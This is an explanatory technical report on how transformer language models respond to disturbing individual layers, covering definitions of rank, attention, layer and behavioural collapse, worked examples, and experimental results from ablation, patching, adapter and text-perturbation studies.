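# Can disturbing single layers make a language model collapse? Definitions, experiments and evidence

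## Layers, the residual stream and ways to disturb them

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Most such models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes text through a stack of layers. The layers have the same design, but each has its own weights, which are numbers set during training. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) write in *Speech and Language Processing* that the stack usually has 12 to 96 layers or more.

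A language model's layers sometimes run under conditions that differ from those in training. Engineers delete some layers to make a model cheaper to run, researchers switch layers off to find out what they contribute, and users enter text full of typing errors. The model's predictions may then get a little worse, or its output may turn into endless repetition. Researchers call the second outcome collapse, though they define it in several ways. Whether disturbing one layer causes collapse depends largely on how the layers pass their results to one another.

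### From text to a prediction

The models in this report are decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and an embedding table maps each token to a vector (a list of numbers). Each vector had 512 numbers in the original 2017 transformer and has 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The model also encodes each token's position.

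At this point the vector for "it" contains no information about the rest of the sentence. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a chicken that didn't cross the road because "it" was too tired, or because "it" was too wide. "It" means the chicken in the first case and the road in the second. Attention, the first of the two steps in a layer, adds this context. It multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the token's own key and the key of every earlier token, divides by the square root of the number of entries in a key, and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted sum of these tokens' values. Because attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, the vector for "it" can't include information from "tired" or "wide", and may contain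 information about both the chicken and the road. Only the vectors for "tired" or "wide" and for the tokens after them can combine that information with the adjective. A layer runs several of these attention computations, called heads, in parallel and combines their outputs.

The feed-forward step, which many papers call the MLP, then processes each token's vector separately. It expands the vector (to 2,048 numbers in the original transformer), applies a simple non-linear function to each entry, and projects the result back to the original length. The entries of the expanded vector are called neurons.

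Each of the two steps adds its output to the token's vector rather than replacing the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a channel through which all layers communicate and which does no processing of its own.

Modern models also normalise a copy of the stream before each step. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, used in the Llama models, skips the subtraction. A layer therefore responds to the direction of the stream vector and hardly at all to its length, so a push of a given size has less effect where the vector is longer.

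After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more. An unembedding matrix then turns the last token's stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The program selects a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process, so a bad token becomes part of the input for all the following ones.

### Why later layers can offset an earlier one

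Write xᵢ for the stream as it enters layer i, and cᵢ for everything that layer i adds. Leaving out normalisation, as Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, do, the update is

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + cᵢ, where cᵢ = Attn(xᵢ) + MLP(xᵢ + Attn(xᵢ)).

Over a stack of n layers this gives a plain sum:

xₙ = x₀ + c₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ₋₁.

Deleting layer i takes cᵢ out of the sum. It also changes every later term, because each later layer computes its addition from a stream that no longer contains cᵢ. The total change at the end is

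Δxₙ = −cᵢ + Δcᵢ₊₁ + … + Δcₙ₋₁.

If the changes in the later terms point roughly along cᵢ, they make up for part of the loss, but if they point elsewhere, the damage grows. The architecture doesn't determine which happens, so the question needs experiments.

Offsetting also happens in undisturbed models. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. If one layer adds (10, 0) to the stream and the next adds (−2, 10), the two additions have a cosine similarity of about −0.2 and sum to (8, 10). The second layer has cancelled a fifth of the first one's addition and added something new at right angles to it. Patrawala and colleagues averaged cosine similarity over about 100,000 tokens and found a typical value of −0.2 between neighbouring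 layers in five of seven model families. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern. The cosine similarity of two random vectors of 4,096 numbers would rarely fall outside ±0.03, so −0.2 is much further from 0 than chance would usually produce.

Some compensation appears only after damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes models in which ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. Part of this compensation needs no special mechanism, because the final normalisation divides the remaining stream by its own length. Suppose the final stream is (6, 8), with length 10, and the first entry represents the correct token. Normalisation turns that entry into 0.6. Removing a head that had added (2, 2) leaves (4, 6), with length 7.2, so the entry becomes 0.55 instead of the 0.4 that the old divisor would give. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) derives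 this effect for real attention heads. Its importance is less clear. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they audited to renormalisation, on one task in which models judged statements true or false.

### Four ways to disturb a layer

The simplest disturbance is a change to the input text. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a basic version, which is to delete one token and record how much the probability of the model's prediction changes. Anyone who can type a prompt can change the text, and a user of a hosted chatbot can change nothing else. But text doesn't allow fine control over a single layer. The smallest possible change is one token (or one character inside it), and it enters below the first layer, so it reaches the layer of interest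 only through all the layers underneath.

A researcher can also leave the text unchanged and alter the activations, the numbers that the model computes while processing the text, at one chosen depth. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, subtracted from the residual stream at a single layer of a Llama chat model the directions along which it varied most across inputs, then passed the rest to the next layer. At a layer where the model's internal representation shifts sharply, removing the top direction made the model drop its usual answer format. The same operation at the 6th or 20th layer left the final answers unchanged. The online guide *Mechanistic Interpretability* describes the common tool for such work, a hook, which is a piece of code that reads or overwrites activations during a run. Because this requires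 control over the running computation, in practice the researcher needs a model with downloadable weights or internal access at the company that runs it.

Deleting or reordering layers changes which layers run, or in what order, without changing any weights. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) did both in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. When they deleted a layer, the residual stream passed to the next layer unchanged, which is equivalent to setting cᵢ to zero. When they swapped two adjacent layers, layer i+1 ran before layer i. Both interventions require access to the model's weights and the ability to edit the code that runs them.

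Finally, one can change the weights. Liu and colleagues took models after fine-tuning (a further round of training on a narrower task), restored the earlier weights in a small group of neighbouring layers, and measured how much worse the predictions became. This method requires a writable copy of the weights. An altered weight affects every token of every later input until someone changes it back, whereas a hook can act on a single token.

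### Measuring the damage

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text. Jurafsky and Martin note that it is the standard measure for language models that does not depend on a particular application. For a text W of N tokens, perplexity is P(W) to the power −1/N, where P(W) is the probability the model assigns to the whole text. *Understanding Perplexity*, an introductory essay, gives the example of a five-word text and a model that assigns each word a probability of 1/4. The perplexity is 4, as if the model had to choose among four equally likely words at every step. If the model gave each word a probability of 1/1,000, the perplexity would be 1,000. Because perplexity averages over tokens, it can hide a local failure. If a model gives 99 tokens a probability of 1/4 and the hundredth a probability of one in ten billion, its perplexity rises only from 4 to about 5.

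The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the disturbed model's predictions differ from the original model's. It is the sum, over all possible next tokens, of the original probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the original to the disturbed probability. If the original model gave two tokens 90% and 10% and the disturbed one gives them 50% each, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.51 instead. Identical predictions give 0. A high KL divergence doesn't necessarily mean worse predictions, because the disturbed model's new predictions may fit real text equally well, in which case its perplexity hardly changes.

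Ablation means removing part of a model to find out what depends on it, and the term covers several operations that differ in strength. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on one prompt, averages 3 over a large body of text, and has the value 1 on another prompt. On the first prompt, zero ablation sets it to 0, a change of 4; mean ablation sets it to 3, a change of 1; and resample ablation sets it to 1, a change of 3. Two teams that both report ablating this neuron may therefore have run quite different experiments.

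### Two damage curves

Ahmad and colleagues conclude from this that every ablation tests a single dose of disturbance, usually one that nobody chose. The alternative is to vary the strength of the disturbance in steps and plot the damage. As an example with invented numbers, suppose two models take a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so that guessing scores 25%.

| Strength of the disturbance | Model A, correct answers | Model B, correct answers |
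|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| One quarter | 68% | 80% |
| One half | 55% | 79% |
| Three quarters | 43% | 78% |
| Full | 30% | 30% |

Model A shows graceful degradation, meaning that its performance falls gradually as the disturbance grows. Model B has a plateau followed by a cliff, with performance staying nearly level and then dropping sharply between the last two steps. An experimenter who tests only at full strength finds no difference between the models, while one who tests only at half strength concludes that B is much sturdier and misses the later drop.

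Most disturbances can be put on such a scale. For changes to text, we can count the altered tokens. For a deletion, we can multiply cᵢ by a factor that runs from 1 (the normal layer) to 0 (no layer). We can also gradually replace old weights with new ones.

Ahmad and colleagues did this with individual neurons, not whole layers. They gave four models pairs of statements, one true and one false, and located the one or two neurons that accounted for a little over half of each model's verdict. They then moved those neurons in steps from their value on one statement to their value on the other, and measured how the contributions of later parts of the model changed. Deleting the neurons would have shown that those parts responded, but not whether they were backups that switch on after a loss or parts that always respond in proportion. Straight lines through three of the steps predicted the responses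 at the steps in between with a median error of 9% of the range, which suggests a proportional response. The response levelled off once the neurons were moved past their value on the other statement, so the straight line holds only up to that point.

A curve can still mislead about whether a model fails suddenly or gradually. Perplexity grows exponentially as the average log-probability per token falls, so equal steps in log-probability can produce perplexities of 7, 20, 55, 148 and 403, which look like a sudden jump on a linear scale. A steady shift in probabilities can also look like a plateau and then a drop in accuracy, because the top-ranked token changes only when another token overtakes it. Averaging over prompts can hide sudden failures. If each prompt fails abruptly but at a different disturbance strength, the mean declines smoothly.

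## What researchers mean by the collapse of a layer

Researchers who write about collapse have chosen very different quantities for the vertical axis of a damage curve. Some measure only vectors or attention weights inside the model, while others look only at the text it produces. The table lists four definitions based on internal measurements.

| Term | What happens | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
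| Rank collapse | The vectors of different tokens in one layer become nearly the same | Distance of the vectors from one common vector, or cosine similarity between tokens |
| Attention collapse | Different tokens distribute their attention in nearly the same way | Approximate rank of the attention matrix |
| Layer collapse | The vector of a given token barely differs between layers | Cosine similarity between layers |
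| Late-layer collapse | The last layer yields less readable information than an earlier one | Accuracy of a small network that reads each layer |

### Rank collapse

Write the vectors of all tokens at one layer as the rows of a matrix X. If all the rows are equal, X has rank one and the model can't tell the tokens apart at that layer. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, measured the distance from that state with the residual

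res(X) = X − 1xᵀ,

where 1 is a column of ones and x is the single row that comes closest to X when repeated for every token. (This residual is a different thing from the residual stream.)

For example, suppose two tokens have the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3). The best common row is their average, (2, 2), and subtracting it leaves residual rows of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The norm of the residual, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is 2. In this example, each token gives attention weight 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to the other, the vectors themselves serve as values, and tokens can attend to later tokens. Attention then outputs (2.2, 1.8) and (1.8, 2.2), which reduces the norm of the residual to 0.4. A second pass with the same weights would reduce it to 0.08.

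A real layer adds this output to the stream, an arrangement called a skip connection. The vectors become (5.2, 2.8) and (2.8, 5.2), and the norm of the residual rises to 2.4. But the part that the tokens share doubles, so the residual's norm falls from 0.45 to 0.29 as a fraction of the whole matrix's norm. Without the skip connection, it would have fallen to 0.10. Ten layers with skip connections would still reduce this fraction to about 0.003 if nothing else intervened.

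Attention weights in a real model depend on the vectors, which speeds up the process. The more alike the tokens are, the more alike their attention weights become, and the faster the next layer mixes them. For a stack of L layers with attention only, Dong and colleagues proved that

‖res(X_L)‖ ≤ (4βH/√d)^((3^L − 1)/2) · ‖res(X₀)‖^(3^L),

where H is the number of heads, d is the length of a query and β is a bound on the size of the weights. Each layer roughly cubes the residual. If the constant in the first bracket were 1, a residual of 0.5 would shrink to 0.125, then 0.002, then less than a hundred-millionth. The bound guarantees collapse only for small weights and a small initial residual, although in their experiments collapse was more widespread than that.

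Dong and colleagues also removed the skip connections from three trained models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, and ran them on 32 excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. The residual shrank rapidly in all three. The feed-forward steps didn't seem to slow this down, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because without skip connections the feed-forward steps receive inputs unlike any in training.

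Tokens can still become alike in a transformer with skip connections. In *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) calculated that the cosine similarity between tokens in a newly initialised transformer approaches 1 as the number of layers, L, grows without limit, unless each layer's addition is scaled down in proportion to 1/√L. Their calculation assumes uniform attention and leaves out normalisation. They also showed that when all tokens are alike, the query and key weights get no learning signal, because changing where a token attends has no effect. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) reports a milder collapse than with ordinary attention in a variant where the attention weights each token receives, as well as those it gives, sum to one.

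Two pairs of vectors can have the same residual but different cosine similarities, because the residual includes differences in length and cosine similarity ignores them. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (3, 3) have a cosine similarity of 1, while (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.6, but the residual makes up 0.45 of the norm for both pairs.

### The dispute over layer normalisation

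Dong and colleagues concluded that layer normalisation plays no role in rank collapse. They wrote the normalisation as a multiplication of the token matrix from the right, which can't raise the rank. That form divides each column (one feature across all tokens) by a single number, whereas normalisation in a language model rescales each row (the vector of one token) separately.

In April 2026, Cirrincione reached a similar conclusion for the row version in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*. If the learned shift is zero and a few mild conditions hold, normalisation does not change the rank of the matrix, so it neither causes nor prevents collapse. This argument is sound, but a small example contradicts Cirrincione's same claim for affine rank, the number of dimensions that the tokens span as points in space. The tokens (1, −1, 0), (2, 0, −2) and (0, −2, 2) meet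 the stated conditions and lie on one straight line, but after normalisation they form a triangle.

*Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (September 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Wu and colleagues as a refutation of Dong's claim. According to that paper, attention with layer normalisation can settle at any rank between one and full. Cirrincione cites the same paper for a different result, that attention with normalisation still collapses exponentially for certain value matrices.

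Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides measuring different things. Exact rank doesn't measure how close vectors are. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 0.001) are almost the same, yet they form a matrix of rank two. A single normalisation can therefore preserve rank while a long stack of layers drives the token vectors together or keeps them apart, depending on the weights. Some weights sustain a high rank, but trained models may not have such weights.

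*Force without transmission* (Hofmann and Mäder, October 2026) suggests that normalisation alone doesn't prevent collapse. Hofmann and Mäder trained small transformers that normalise before every attention and feed-forward step. During training they multiplied the skip connection by a factor that fell from 1 to 0.02, and the token vectors collapsed.

### Attention collapse and lazy layers

Sanyal, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Collapses*, looked at the attention matrix instead of the token vectors. Each row of this matrix holds the weights that one token gives to the others. They computed the matrix's singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure the strength of the separate patterns that make it up, and defined the approximate rank as the smallest k for which

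σ₁² + … + σₖ² ≥ 0.9 × (σ₁² + … + σ_T²),

where T is the number of tokens. They averaged this over 100 sequences of 100 tokens and took the highest value among a layer's heads, so a layer scores near 1 only if all its heads have collapsed. Many deeper layers in GPT-2 models with 24, 36 and 48 layers did. Sanyal and colleagues call them lazy layers and report the same pattern in newer models, including Llama 3 8B and Falcon-7B.

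A lazy layer does not necessarily make the tokens alike. If both tokens in the earlier example used the weights (0.5, 0.5), attention would add (2, 2) to each, giving (5, 3) and (3, 5), and the difference between them would stay the same.

If a decoder's attention matrix has a rank of exactly one, every token puts its whole weight on the first token. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row is (1, 0, 0, …), and the other rows must equal it because each row sums to one. Sanyal and colleagues describe lazy layers as averaging almost uniformly over the sequence, which doesn't fit this extreme case. Hofmann and Mäder did find nearly uniform attention in their collapsed networks. Its entropy, which is highest when attention is evenly spread, was 0.94 to 0.99 of the maximum, against 0.65 to 0.69 in healthy networks. Other researchers use "entropy collapse" for the opposite condition,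 in which attention concentrates on too few tokens.

Sanyal and colleagues tested whether lazy layers hold anything useful by training a 12-layer GPT-2 and initializing new four-layer models with blocks of four of its layers. The first two blocks, with average ranks of 8.40 and 9.48, gave the new models a clear advantage. The last block, with an average rank of 1.22, did no better than random weights. This may be because its layers had moved furthest from their original place in the stack, so their inputs were the least familiar. The middle block had also moved and still transferred well, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The experiment only tested how useful these layers are to a new model, and the original model may still depend on them.

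He et al. (2026), in *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, also found redundant attention layers. They attribute this to sparse attention patterns, token vectors that are already too similar, and small attention outputs. They found the redundancy even in randomly initialised models, so training can't be the only cause.

### Layer collapse in a diffusion language model

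A diffusion language model doesn't write from left to right. It starts with masked positions and fills them in over many passes, and every token can attend to every other. Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, studied one such model, LLaDA-8B. They use "layer collapse" for a group of early layers with nearly identical activations that a single very large value dominates. Their measure is

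sim(i, j) = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ),

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors of the same token at layers i and j, and the average runs over tokens and texts. Rank collapse concerns different tokens in one layer, whereas this measure follows one token through different layers.

In tests on 128 texts of 2,048 tokens, early layers of LLaDA-8B were almost identical over spans of more than 15 layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary left-to-right model with nearly the same architecture, had distinct early layers and more similar late ones. Much of LLaDA's similarity came from channel 3848, one fixed entry in every token's vector. Its value was up to five times as large as the next largest outlier, at all positions in the text and through roughly the first half of the layers. One entry of that size can dominate the cosine similarity between two vectors. For example, (15, 3, 0) and (15, 0, 3) have a similarity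 of 0.96, which drops to 0 without the first entry. When Conzelmann and colleagues left channel 3848 out of the calculation, LLaDA's layers looked less alike, though still more alike than Llama's.

They then removed the channel from the running model and tested it on a small subset of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 83% to 0%. The model repeated the word "buy" when asked what 16 glasses would cost. Removing the largest channel of Llama-3.1-8B, number 291, lowered accuracy only from 83% to 79%.

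Setting the largest channel to zero is a much bigger change in LLaDA than in Llama. LLaDA's largest channel is far larger than the rest, while Llama's largest channels are similar in size and the top one changes from layer to layer. Conzelmann and colleagues compare LLaDA's channel to a constant bias. If it is close to constant, mean ablation, which replaces the channel with its average value, would disturb the model far less than setting it to zero, and the damage might be much smaller.

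The same collapsed layers were robust to other disturbances. When Conzelmann and colleagues stored the weights with only 3 bits each, LLaDA's score on GSM8K dropped by 1.8%, while Llama's dropped by 64.7%. When they set half of all weights to zero, LLaDA scored 8.4% better with the zeros concentrated in the early layers than in the late ones, while Llama scored 8.4% worse. Their pruning method accounts for the size of activations, so it keeps the weights connected to the large channel.

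Conzelmann and colleagues attribute the collapse to overtraining of the early layers, which they infer from the statistics of the weight matrices. To test this more directly, they trained two 160-million-parameter models that differed only in the training objective. Average similarity among the first four layers was 0.877 in the diffusion model and 0.818 in the left-to-right model. Among the last four layers, it was lower in the diffusion model, at 0.787 compared with 0.829. This difference links the redundant early layers to the diffusion objective. But the small diffusion model had no dominant channel, and DREAM-7B, a diffusion model fine-tuned from the left-to-right Qwen-2.5-7B, kept Qwen's pattern. The evidence that disturbing one channel can make a diffusion model collapse therefore comes only from LLaDA-8B.

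### Late-layer collapse

In *Controlling Logical Collapse in LLMs via Algebraic Ontology Projection over F2*, Miyashita (2026) trained a small network to read category relations, such as "an eagle is a bird", from a model's activations at each layer. Miyashita uses "late-layer collapse" to mean that the network's accuracy at the final layer is more than 10 percentage points below its accuracy at the best layer.

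The evidence for this collapse is weak. The test set has only 15 pairs of concepts, so each pair counts for 6.7 percentage points, and two more wrong answers are enough to meet the criterion. Miyashita reports collapse in 7 of 10 conditions, but the paper's table of peak and final accuracies shows it in only 4. Three of these are drops of two pairs, all in Qwen2.5. The largest drop, from 86.67% to 60%, is in a condition that the table marks as stable. Such a drop also need not harm the model's output, because the last layers prepare the next-token prediction, and a category relation can become harder to read there without making that prediction worse.

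### Criteria based on the output

Behavioural criteria are based on the model's output text, and most of them measure repetition. A simple measure is the share of distinct bigrams, which is the number of different pairs of neighbouring words divided by the number of all pairs. Twenty repetitions of "buy" contain 19 pairs, all the same, for a score of 0.05. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses runs of four words or punctuation marks, and flags an output if it has at least eight runs and at least half of them are repeats. The twenty repetitions of "buy" contain 17 runs, only one of them distinct, so 94% are repeats. Eight repetitions would not be flagged, because they contain only five runs. A cut-off for four-word runs can't be applied unchanged to bigrams, because normal prose often repeats pairs like "of the".

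Other thresholds depend on the application. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) sets the threshold at a four-word repetition score of 0.30 in two consecutive 32-word windows, so that one repeated phrase doesn't count as collapse. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), on language models with some weights removed, measures how much of the output one short recurring phrase takes up.

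Researchers also need a rule for deciding whether a whole set of answers shows collapse. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) applies one to steering, in which a researcher adds a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A model at a given steering strength is healthy if at most 20% of its answers are loops or nearly empty, and it has crashed if at least 80% are in every test condition. The wide gap between these limits allows for gradual decline. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) uses a second language model to rate coherence from 1 to 5 and keeps only settings with an average rating above 2.5. At some of the strongest settings, the second model returned refusals instead of ratings for all the texts, so an analysis that drops missing ratings would leave out some of the worst failures.

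Perplexity can mislead when researchers apply it to generated text. A separate model usually computes the score, and repetition is easy to predict, so a rule that flags only high perplexity would miss repetitive text. *Open CDLM* (2026) reports a perplexity of 4.14 for texts that repeat themselves and 22.16 for texts stitched together from unrelated passages. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes both kinds of failure under steering. Gemma-3 repeated words with low perplexity, while Llama-3.2 reached a perplexity of 1,870 and Qwen2.5 switched to Chinese tokens at more than 2,400.

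For perplexity on real text, a useful reference point is a model that predicts each token only from how often it occurs. Hofmann and Mäder put such a model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) at 7.64 on their data, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2,080. A disturbed model near this level has lost almost all of its ability to use context.

Repetition counts also miss some collapses. *ECHO* (2026) examines models damaged by further training on human preferences. The standard count caught a run in which 96% of samples degenerated into loops. It missed failures that began only after the visible answer had ended, text that kept changing its surface form, and cases where a family of related words took over instead of a single word. Speech models can also fall silent, which leaves nothing to count. *Open CDLM* gives an example of three versions of one article that differ only in names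 and numbers. Each version may look normal on its own, so a reader can detect the collapse only by comparing them.

### Where the definitions disagree

A layer can count as collapsed on an internal measure even when the model still works. Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, trained a 24-layer GPT-2 Medium and plotted the cosine similarity between tokens at layers 12 and 24. The most common value at both layers was 1, yet the model's perplexity was 20.85. The token vectors can't all have been identical at the last layer, or the model would have made the same prediction at every position, so small differences between nearly parallel vectors must have carried the information. A modified attention step kept the tokens further apart and lowered perplexity to 19.61. The similarity may therefore have made the model's predictions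 slightly worse, although the modification also changed how attention scores pass between layers.

In Hofmann and Mäder's experiment, the internal and behavioural measures agreed, at least at first. They subtracted the average token vector from each token at the last layer and computed the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. For example, singular values of 2, 1 and 1 give (4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5. They counted networks with a stable rank below 1.5 as collapsed. These networks had a loss of 7.55 to 7.63, almost as bad as predicting from token frequencies alone, and a perplexity about six to seven times that of healthy networks.

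A network's rank can recover while its loss remains higher than normal. After Hofmann and Mäder restored the skip connection and continued training, 42 networks regained at least half of the healthy rank, but all of them still had a higher loss than healthy networks at the same step, equivalent to 23% to 75% higher perplexity. Some of that gap may reflect the training time lost during the collapse. In a separate test, they left the skip connection unchanged and multiplied the learning rate by 16 for 200 updates. All eight networks lost rank and regained it without treatment, but ended with more than twice the perplexity of undisturbed copies.

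Those networks performed worse but were still usable. A model can also fail completely without rank collapse. For example, shuffling the rows of the unembedding matrix would turn the predictions into nonsense, even though every layer would process a given text exactly as before and the token vectors would stay just as distinct. Less artificial causes include damage to a single weight and the decay of the running state that Mamba models carry from token to token instead of using attention. Conversely, the early layers of LLaDA-8B count as collapsed, yet the model answers 83% of the test problems correctly, and removing the channel that makes those layers look alike ruins the output.

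## How altered text changes each layer

Suppose a model solves a maths problem but fails when the same problem contains a few typing errors. The errors can affect every layer, so the layer "responsible" for the failure could mean the one where the vectors change most, the one where undoing the change restores the correct answer, or the one where a small repair works best. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) measured all three in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* and found that they were often different layers.

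### Three measures of responsibility

Layer-wise representation divergence (LRD) measures how far altered text moves the vectors at a layer. Labiosa and colleagues ran a model on both versions of a text, averaged the vectors of all tokens at layer L, and computed

LRD(L) = 1 − cos(h_clean, h_altered),

where the two h are the averages. For example, averages of (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.96 and therefore a divergence of 0.04. Averaging makes it possible to compare texts with different numbers of tokens, but a large change in one token can almost disappear in a long text. A few very large entries can also hold the cosine near 1, as they do in LLaDA-8B.

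Activation patching tests whether the change at a layer affects the answer. Labiosa and colleagues saved a layer's vectors from a run on the clean text, then ran the model on the altered text and replaced that layer's vectors with the saved ones. The score is the share of problems failed on the altered text that the model solves after patching. As a control, they patched all layers at once, which should rescue nearly every answer. If this rescued fewer than 80% of the failed problems, they treated the model's results as exploratory.

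The third measure uses adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. Labiosa and colleagues attached them to about five neighbouring layers at a time, trained them on altered maths problems with correct solutions, and measured the change in accuracy on altered problems.

### Where the vectors move

The experiments tested five models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters, mostly on GSM8K, using six kinds of alteration. Five of them affected 5% or 10% of the characters: typos, wrong spacing, swapped upper and lower case, speech-like misspellings, and the errors that text-recognition software makes on scans. The sixth replaced 20% of the words with homophones, such as "there" for "their".

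In Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2 9B, divergence was large in the earliest layers and 21% to 60% lower by the last layer. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, divergence started small and grew with depth. Homophones were the only alteration for which these three models ended with clearly less divergence than they started with. The growth was stronger in larger models. The ratio of average divergence in the deepest third of the layers to that in the shallowest third was 1.59 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, 2.90 in the 7B version and 4.10 in the 14B version.

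With three other kinds of character error, neither model came close to collapse, and Llama 3 changed more internally than Phi-3.5 but kept more of its correct answers. Divergence at the last layer was 0.066 to 0.105 in Llama 3 (angles of about 21 to 26 degrees) and 0.016 to 0.023 in Phi-3.5 (about 10 to 12 degrees). Llama 3 kept 87% to 90% of the answers it had got right on clean text, while Phi-3.5 kept 60% to 72%.

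### Where restoring the clean state helps

Patching, which restores a layer's clean state, rescued the most answers in layers 1 to 8 of Phi-3.5 and at layer 1 of Llama 3. It tended to rescue fewer answers in layers that diverged more. The rank correlation between divergence and the share of rescued answers was −0.88 in Phi-3.5 and −0.72 in Llama 3.

These are the only two of the five models in which the full patch worked well enough. Mistral's correlation was similar (−0.75), but Qwen2.5 7B's was almost zero and Gemma 2's was positive (+0.39). The patching tests used only 50 pairs of problems for Phi-3.5 and 100 for Llama 3. Neighbouring layers also behave so similarly that, by the paper's estimate, each correlation rests on the equivalent of three to five independent layers. The larger Qwen2.5 14B passed the check, but its best layer for patching was number 23 of 48, not an early one.

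The method may produce part of this pattern. If a patch covers the whole prompt, the layers above it compute with clean values and the layers below it keep the damaged ones. Each new token of the solution attends to the prompt at every layer, so a patch at layer 1 cleans almost everything the token can read, while a patch at layer 30 cleans very little. Patching deeper layers would therefore recover fewer answers even if no layer were special. In Llama 3, where divergence grows with depth, this alone would produce a negative correlation between divergence and recovery.

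Phi-3.5 is harder to explain, because its divergence declines with depth overall, which should make the correlation positive. A strongly negative correlation would fit a divergence that drops right after the embedding and then rises slowly, since a rank correlation gives a slight rise the same weight as a steep one. The result is still a reason not to blame the layer that changes most, because a large divergence in a deep layer may only be the accumulated effect of damage that entered much earlier.

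### Where adapters help

The table shows how adapters changed accuracy on altered problems, in percentage points, in the three models that Labiosa and colleagues considered usable for this test. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Model | Layers 0–4 | Worst group of layers | Deepest group | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −1.4 | −5.3 (layers 10–14) | +0.2 | −8.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.6 | −7.8 (layers 8–11) | +0.3 | −13.6 |
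| Llama 3 8B | −2.5 | −6.4 (layers 5–9) | +1.1 | −9.9 |

Labiosa and colleagues attribute the losses to "cascade disruption", in which an adapter also changes how the model processes clean text, so every later layer receives unfamiliar input. They compared adapted and original models on clean text and found no difference below the adapter and some difference in every layer above it. The total difference was largest for adapters in the earliest layers.

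The table fits this explanation only in part. Adapters in the earliest layers disturbed later computation the most but reduced accuracy much less than adapters in the middle. The table also doesn't match the abstract's claim that the layers picked out by the diagnostics were the worst places for adapters in all three models. In Phi-3.5, patching picked out layers 1 to 8, where adapters lowered accuracy by only about one point. In Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, divergence was greatest in the deep layers, where adapters did the least harm.

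An earlier version of the test showed large gains, but it cut off every solution after 100 tokens and scored unfinished ones as empty, which favoured adapters that made the model write less. One Phi-3.5 adapter appeared to add 7.3 points under that limit, but lost 3.5 points when the limit was 512 tokens. Any study that counts empty or unfinished answers as collapse could make the same mistake.

### Six kinds of altered text in smaller models

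In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied how much they damaged the text. They altered 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways and ran them through four GPT-2 models and two small Qwen2.5 models. The table shows perplexity for the smallest GPT-2, calculated from the paper's average losses. Its perplexity on the unaltered passages was about 50.

| Alteration | 5% altered | 30% altered | 50% altered |
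|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 440 | 1,360 | 840 |
| Keyboard typos | 370 | 1,330 | 1,060 |
| Random tokens | 120 | 5,270 | 27,900 |
| Random words | 110 | 1,600 | 5,220 |
| Synonyms | 68 | 230 | 430 |
| Shuffled tokens | 79 | 410 | 1,020 |

With half of the tokens replaced, perplexity was more than 500 times its normal value. Some of that increase would occur even without behavioural collapse, because the formula scores the altered text, including random tokens that no model can predict. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens. A model that predicted the intact half as well as before, and gave each random token a chance of 1 in 50,257, would already have a perplexity of about 1,600. The rest of the increase could mean that the intact tokens became harder to predict, or that the model gave the random ones even less than a 1 in 50,257 chance. We can't tell from these figures how much each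 contributed.

The same problem occurs in the opposite direction with random characters. Perplexity fell from 1,360 to 840 as the text got worse, probably because heavily damaged words break up into very short tokens, which are easier to guess.

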